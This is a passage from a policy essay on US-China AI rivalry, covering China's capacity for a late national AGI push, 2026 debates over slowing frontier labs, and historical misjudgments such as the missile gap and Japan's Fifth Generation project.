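Something like this has already happened with chips, where American controls pushed Beijing into a much larger effort to replace foreign suppliers. But Chinese officials were reacting to the loss of goods they needed, which is a stronger provocation than a commission's recommendation that Congress never carried out. Beijing's alarm over Mythos also came from what an American model could do. If capabilities worry Chinese leaders more than speeches do, softer language in Washington would remove only part of the pressure, and American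 companies could set off a race just by building more capable models.

The main reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that the lack of a Chinese AGI programme today is little reassurance, because a state can start late and still move fast. On this view, Beijing could create a programme within months. In its 2024 chapter, the USCC recalls Project 596, the national programme that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964, nineteen years after the American one. The planning commission's action over Manus shows that officials can also override private companies quickly.

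A critic of the race offers an unexpected version of this reply. In a comment that Lovely reprinted in Obsolete, the pseudonymous writer Gwern passed on what the physicist Steve Hsu had heard from investors, officials and researchers in China in 2024. Hsu, who has long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West, found no interest in an AI arms race. The people he heard from were confident that China could catch up on anything important a few years later. Hsu also thought Chinese science was excellent at following up a known result once the government set a clear target.

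This is second-hand anecdote from before R1, but Gwern uses it to ask what the United States would do after winning a race. If Xi Jinping responded by declaring a national emergency and starting a project that succeeded a year later, Washington could spend that year attacking the Chinese project, trying to negotiate a ban, or enjoying very fast economic growth while China caught up. Gwern doubts that the people who want a race have chosen among these, and the commission's recommendation covers only acquiring AGI. Supporters could answer that a year's lead in superintelligence might be worth far more than a year's lead in nuclear weapons, because the AI could improve itself. But the case for racing would then depend more on that prediction about the technology than on anything China is doing now.

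Late mobilization would also be harder in AI than the bomb comparison suggests. Beijing could merge the labs by decree and give them the country's best chips, but it couldn't supply chips that its factories can't yet make. It has also been better at stopping companies than at coordinating them. A forced merger might reduce the competition between labs that has produced China's best models. These obstacles give Washington some time to respond to signs of a national project, such as pooled hardware or the sudden disappearance of leading researchers from their companies, which makes it less urgent to start a megaproject first.

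### The debate over slowing down

By the autumn of 2026, the American debate had turned to whether frontier developers should slow down. The obvious objection was that the US might lose its lead if American labs paused while Chinese ones continued. That risk exists whether or not Beijing directs the Chinese labs, since DeepSeek can keep training models without a government order.

But Chinese labs might not keep up their present pace if American labs slowed down. Chan puts them several months or more behind the American frontier and lists distillation among the ways they have stayed that close. With fewer new American models to learn from, they would probably improve more slowly, though their own research would still produce gains. The US might therefore lose only part of its lead in a short slowdown, but a long one would be much riskier, especially if Chinese chip production grew in the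 meantime.

The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November. Any agreement to limit frontier development would depend on Beijing's ability to restrain its labs. The evidence of state control that most worries American hawks is mildly encouraging in this respect, because a government that can approve chip purchases, hold up model releases and keep engineers in the country has the means to enforce a limit. If the labs were as independent of the state as some accounts imply, Beijing would have much less to offer in negotiations.

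The USCC's commissioners distrust such talks. In 2024 they accused China of using the promise of dialogue on narrow common interests to derail American competition, and noted that a 2023 agreement to cooperate on subjects including AI had not changed China's behaviour. In their 2026 report, published days before the Shenzhen summit, they judged, according to Gertz, that the party's idea of "constructive strategic stability" had not lessened its efforts to weaken the United States.

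Their objection is about Beijing's good faith, and negotiators could partly address it by insisting on inspection. The labs' independence is a different problem, because Beijing could sign an agreement sincerely and still not know what its labs were doing, as the September investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot suggests.

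## Earlier misjudgments of rivals' state technology programmes

American officials and experts have both overestimated and underestimated rivals' technology programmes. In the late 1950s, US intelligence agencies expected hundreds of Soviet missiles that did not exist. A decade earlier, the CIA had thought the first Soviet atomic bomb was probably four years away when it was only weeks away. Other errors were about whether a government could get its own ministries and companies to carry out a plan. These have more in common with the dispute over China's labs than errors about what a rival could build.

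### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, claimed that the missiles were in mass production. American U-2 spy planes had photographed the test range but not most of the places where the Soviets might deploy the missiles. Analysts therefore had almost no information about how many missiles were ready to fire, although they knew a good deal about the missile itself.

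In December 1957, US intelligence analysts wrote that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. They would have preferred not to give numbers but did so because defence planners needed them, according to a 1968 review by the intelligence official Howard Stoertz, preserved in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

That number had earlier appeared in official estimates, which predicted about 500 long-range Soviet bombers, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection. The estimates assumed that a Moscow factory built the planes in batches of ten. CIA economists studied photographs of the planes' tail numbers and found endings such as 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 25 to 29. The factory was making batches of five, so the forecast was about twice as high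 as it should have been. Air Force intelligence then applied the figure of 500 to missiles.

The table shows how the forecast for mid-1963 changed as evidence came in.

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350 to 450 | 640 | no separate figure |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150 to 300 | 550 | 100 to 200 |
| September 1961 | 75 to 125 | about 250 | no separate figure |
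| Actual launchers, mid-1963 | 91 | | |

Estimates of Soviet missile strength began to affect policy before anyone could check them. After Sputnik, Washington expanded aid to students and started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. The search for missile sites also led to the U-2 flight that the Soviets shot down in May 1960, which ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. The missile gap became a major issue in that year's presidential campaign. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he realized only later that the Air Force and the CIA had separate estimates.

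Satellite evidence established in the summer of 1961 that the United States had more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, had already told the CIA that Khrushchev was bluffing. The September estimate, published in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), lowered the estimated current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Later analysis put the true number that summer at four, compared with the 140 to 200 that the agencies had forecast eighteen months earlier.

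Soviet leaders apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first model of ICBM and wait for a better one. The first model needed enormous support facilities and a fuel that crews could not leave in the missile for long. Analysts had seen a powerful, reliable rocket in the tests and assumed Moscow would build many.

The analysts also held, in Stoertz's words, that a lack of firm evidence of deployment "could not be interpreted to mean absence of deployment". That assumption is sensible for a handful of sites but much less so for hundreds. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated that the predicted force would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Nobody could find any sign of an effort on that scale, but the agencies attributed the lack of evidence to gaps in U-2 coverage.

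Assumptions about Soviet aims also affected the estimates. British analysts used much the same raw intelligence as the Americans but made different assumptions, and their ICBM estimates were more accurate. They did worse on medium-range missiles, which the Americans judged well. The September 1961 estimate that cut the ICBM figure also confirmed an earlier estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range launchers, most of them within range of Europe.

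Money and rivalry pushed up estimates of Soviet missile strength. The Air Force wanted a large American missile force and consistently gave the highest estimates. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. The Army and Navy also stood to gain from their low estimates, because a smaller Soviet threat weakened the Air Force's claim on the budget, yet those estimates were the closest to the truth. If someone benefits from an estimate, that is a reason to check it, but it does not show that the estimate is wrong.

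### The Soviet computer network

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organizations. In the Soviet Union the word covered much of computing, including early AI. At its congress in October 1961, the Soviet Communist Party decided to use cybernetics in managing the country. According to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, a group of scientists published the collection *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* just before the congress opened.

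In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an aide to President Kennedy, warned that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics could give Moscow a tremendous advantage in running its economy. In an undated report on Soviet AI research, the CIA reasoned that machines that improved economic and strategic decisions would help "a relatively monolithic system, such as the Soviet one". Kennedy's science adviser set up a panel to study the subject, but the United States did not start a crash programme.

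The CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) recorded six new research institutes and more than 100 newly observed computer centres in one year. Some of the centres were expected to join several thousand others in a Unified Information Network, to collect and process data for managing the whole country. The report described this work as "still at an early stage", but was less cautious in describing a "marked acceleration" of Soviet efforts, for which much of the evidence was new institutes, journals, conferences and plans.

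Peters reports in *How Not to Network a Nation* that the Soviet Union tried numerous times between 1959 and 1989 to build a national computer network and failed each time. The military engineer Anatoly Kitov proposed the first, which would have linked computers at large factories and government agencies, but *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) notes that he never won Khrushchev's support. Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician in Kiev, then spent years promoting a larger plan called OGAS.

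*InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) traces these proposals as officials circulated, debated and revised them. The statistical administration, the finance ministry and the planners each wanted to control any national system, or at least to keep the others from controlling it. Industrial ministries built their own computer centres, which were often incompatible, and were reluctant to let outsiders see their figures. Glushkov's design also made the project harder. The Times Higher Education review of Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* describes the design as complex and rigidly directed, almost the opposite of the flexible networks that Western engineers were developing.

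The Soviet Union was also short of computers, with about 5,500 in January 1970 against 62,500 in the United States. The CIA had singled out a new computer, the BESM-6, as the outstanding Soviet advance of 1965, but warned that it would take years to become widely available. Soviet factories made about 350 over two decades.

Peters argues that the usual picture of the two systems was backwards. The American military network ARPANET, which went online in 1969, grew out of well-managed state subsidies and collaboration among researchers, while Soviet agencies competed with one another and blocked a common project. The American analysts had expected a party decision to produce coordinated work. Their facts about institutes and computer centres may all have been correct, but a ministry could open a computer centre for its own purposes and count it towards a national plan it had no intention of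 joining.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to build "Fifth Generation" computers. The computers were meant to reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and ordinary language, and run many operations in parallel. Japanese companies had recently taken large shares of the world car and memory chip markets, and many Americans gave MITI much of the credit.

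Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan could take the lead in computing, and with it much of the economic power of the future. They wanted the United States to respond with a national effort. Feigenbaum was a leading developer of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. He had also co-founded companies that sold them, so he knew the technology well and stood to gain from more government spending on it.

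Governments did spend more. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over the following decade. Its managers promised a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for naval commanders. They had military reasons for wanting all three, but the Japanese project helped them persuade Congress. Britain and the European Community started computing programmes of their own.

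By 1992 MITI had spent roughly $400 million. Its researchers had built working parallel machines and a body of software in logic programming, their chosen approach, but the machines could not hold a conversation or understand language as originally planned. Ordinary commercial computers had become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted special hardware for logical inference, and MITI offered the software free to anyone. The American initiative also fell well short of its goals for machine intelligence, though it funded useful work on parallel computing.

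In *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), the political scientist Chalmers Johnson argued that Japan's trade and industry ministry had guided the country's industrial growth from the 1920s to the 1970s. Officials worked through private companies, using cheap credit, import licences, control of foreign currency and informal advice that was risky for managers to ignore. Johnson called this a "developmental state", one that sets economic goals and uses markets to reach them, and showed that strong state guidance can coexist with private ownership.

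Even in its strongest years, MITI did not always get its way, and its considerable power to grant or refuse permission did not let it pick the companies that would succeed. In the early 1950s, it delayed permission for the company that became Sony to pay for an American transistor licence. A decade later, it tried to limit the number of Japanese carmakers, but Honda started making cars anyway.

In *Divided Sun* (1995), Scott Callon studied MITI's high-technology projects from 1975 to 1993, including the Fifth Generation, and found considerable conflict behind the appearance of cooperation. MITI fought with other ministries over jurisdiction. The companies that were supposed to collaborate were competitors, and they protected their own research. They saw little commercial value in the Fifth Generation project, so they were reluctant to fund it and left MITI to pay.

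Johnson and Callon disagree less than their titles might suggest. For most of the years Johnson studied, Japanese industry was catching up, so officials could see which technologies to acquire, and companies needed the foreign currency that officials controlled. By the 1980s the big electronics companies had their own money and laboratories, and nobody knew what the next generation of computers should look like. American observers expected the ministry to repeat its earlier success even though neither condition still held.

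Chinese chipmaking today is closer to the catching up that Johnson described. Frontier AI in China is closer to the open-ended research that Callon studied, though the labs still learn partly from American models.

### Two underestimates

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. In July the CIA had put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. It repeated those dates on 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before President Truman announced it. By then an American weather plane had picked up radioactive debris from the test.

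American analysts had seen little inside the Soviet atomic programme. They knew something about uranium supplies, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets would struggle for many years to find enough good ore. Those beliefs made a late date for the first Soviet bomb seem reasonable. In response to the unexpectedly early Soviet test, Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and his advisers soon proposed a much larger military budget.

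Soviet mining in Eastern Europe and Central Asia had supplied more uranium than the Americans expected. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for Moscow, had given Soviet scientists details of the American plutonium bomb, and they copied its design. Stalin had also put Lavrenti Beria, the head of his security apparatus, in charge of the bomb project. Beria could take scientists, prisoners and materials from almost any other part of the state.

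This case qualifies the others by showing that a state which coordinates badly in general can still run one urgent project very well. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb in four years, but its ministries could not build a shared computer network in thirty. The bomb project had a proven design to copy, one powerful man in charge, and first claim on resources. The network required dozens of agencies to give up information and power to a common system, and nobody was able or willing to force them.

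In August 2023, Huawei released its Mate 60 Pro phone. The analysis firm TechInsights opened one and found a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest foundry. This was a surprise because American rules from October 2022 were meant to limit Chinese factories to much older technology, and many people in Washington had assumed that China could not make such a chip without the most advanced lithography machines, which it could not buy.

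Public evidence had already cast doubt on that assumption. TSMC had made its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 with the older kind of machine, and TechInsights had found a similar SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in 2022, a year before the phone came out. Observers had concentrated on the machine that China lacked and paid too little attention to what engineers could do with the older ones.

Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House Select Committee, called for an end to all American technology exports to Huawei and SMIC. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the government had no evidence that China could make 7-nanometre chips at scale. Her caution has proved fairly sound, since Chinese foundries still struggled to make their best chips in large numbers in 2026. It was a mistake to think SMIC could not make the chip, but the sale of a phone containing it was also poor evidence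 that export controls had failed.

### Recurring errors

In all three overestimates, observers mistook plans for results. Khrushchev's boasts, the party's decision on cybernetics and MITI's ten-year programme were evidence of what officials wanted, or wanted others to believe. Inlow used a better method. He worked out what a large missile force would require, then looked for it. The same method could help analysts assess claims about Chinese AI. If a provincial plan promises an industry worth 100 billion yuan, they can look for the customers, electricity and computing power it would need.

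Analysts also treated a state as one actor. The CIA called the Soviet system relatively monolithic, and Americans in the 1980s spoke of "Japan, Inc." This view can occasionally be right, as it was for the Soviet bomb project under Beria. It depends on whether someone has the authority to override the competing agencies and is using it. China's State Council put its 2017 AI plan under an office involving fifteen government bodies. That arrangement looks much more like the Soviet network than the bomb project, though Xi Jinping could presumably appoint someone with wider powers.

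Worst-case estimates can be sensible in defence planning. McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*, said security "depends upon assuming a worst plausible case". He thought the Soviet Union was probably not seeking the ability to destroy America's nuclear forces in a first strike, but called the question irrelevant "in a sense", because the United States would keep enough weapons to retaliate anyway. Planners can reason about Chinese labs the same way, but others may then repeat their assumption as a description of what a lab is doing.

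The missile gap shows how easily analysts confuse what a rival can do with what it will do. The December 1957 estimate of 500 missiles described what the Soviets could have. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that analysts had begun to estimate what the Soviets intended to build instead, and that there was no gap. Senators were suspicious. Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by asking why the government had changed its "yardstick", and the CIA's director spent the day defending the lower numbers, which were still far too high. Anyone who now distinguishes between the Chinese state's power to compel AI labs and its use of that power can expect similar suspicion.

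Some agencies, including the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, benefited from alarm. The Joint Chiefs used ambiguous intelligence about a Soviet defence system called Tallinn to argue for an American missile defence, Nike-X. The State Department's historians write that Tallinn proved weak and posed no major threat to American retaliation. Such interests can bias the choice of evidence even when nobody lies, because officials who need a programme notice the reports that support it.

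Analysts have underestimated rivals' programmes as well as overestimated them. In 1949 they were too confident that the Soviets lacked uranium, and before 2023 many people were too confident that China lacked the right machines. Forecasts of Soviet ICBMs were inflated in 1960, but the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, later found the official forecast too low. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he expected 600 to 700 launchers in the 1968 fiscal year, compared with 514 to 582 in the official estimate of 1965. Analysts who conclude from the missile gap that every warning about China is exaggerated would be making a similar mistake. Chinese ministries often compete with one another, but this may not continue.

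### Why the comparison is limited

These five cases can suggest what to check, but they can't show how often American judgments about rivals are wrong. Historians and officials return to them because the errors were large and had interesting consequences, whereas correct estimates rarely lead to a book or a Senate hearing. For example, the accurate count of Soviet medium-range missiles is much less famous than the ICBM error in the same document. The three overestimates and two underestimates therefore don't show which error is more likely with China. Estimating that would require a full list of past forecasts, including the unremarkable correct ones, and a consistent way to score them.

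Soviet missiles are also a weak comparison for the capability of Chinese labs. Americans had no way to count the missiles before they had satellites, but anyone with enough hardware can download DeepSeek's or Moonshot's open models and compare them with American ones. Published scores may overstate a model's ability because labs can tune models for well-known tests, but outsiders can test them on new problems. A Chinese lab would therefore find it hard to bluff about a released model for years, as Khrushchev did about missiles for four.

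Analysts cannot tell from a lab's open models how many chips it has, what it keeps unreleased, or whether it does separate work for the armed forces. They can also learn almost nothing about who chose the research. In that respect the labs are more like the Soviet network or MITI's projects, where the hard question was how officials, engineers and companies dealt with one another. Gerovitch and Peters could study the Soviet arguments because the state had collapsed and participants could talk. For China, analysts have company filings, leaks and the occasional public order, which may give a misleading picture that outsiders cannot correct for many years.
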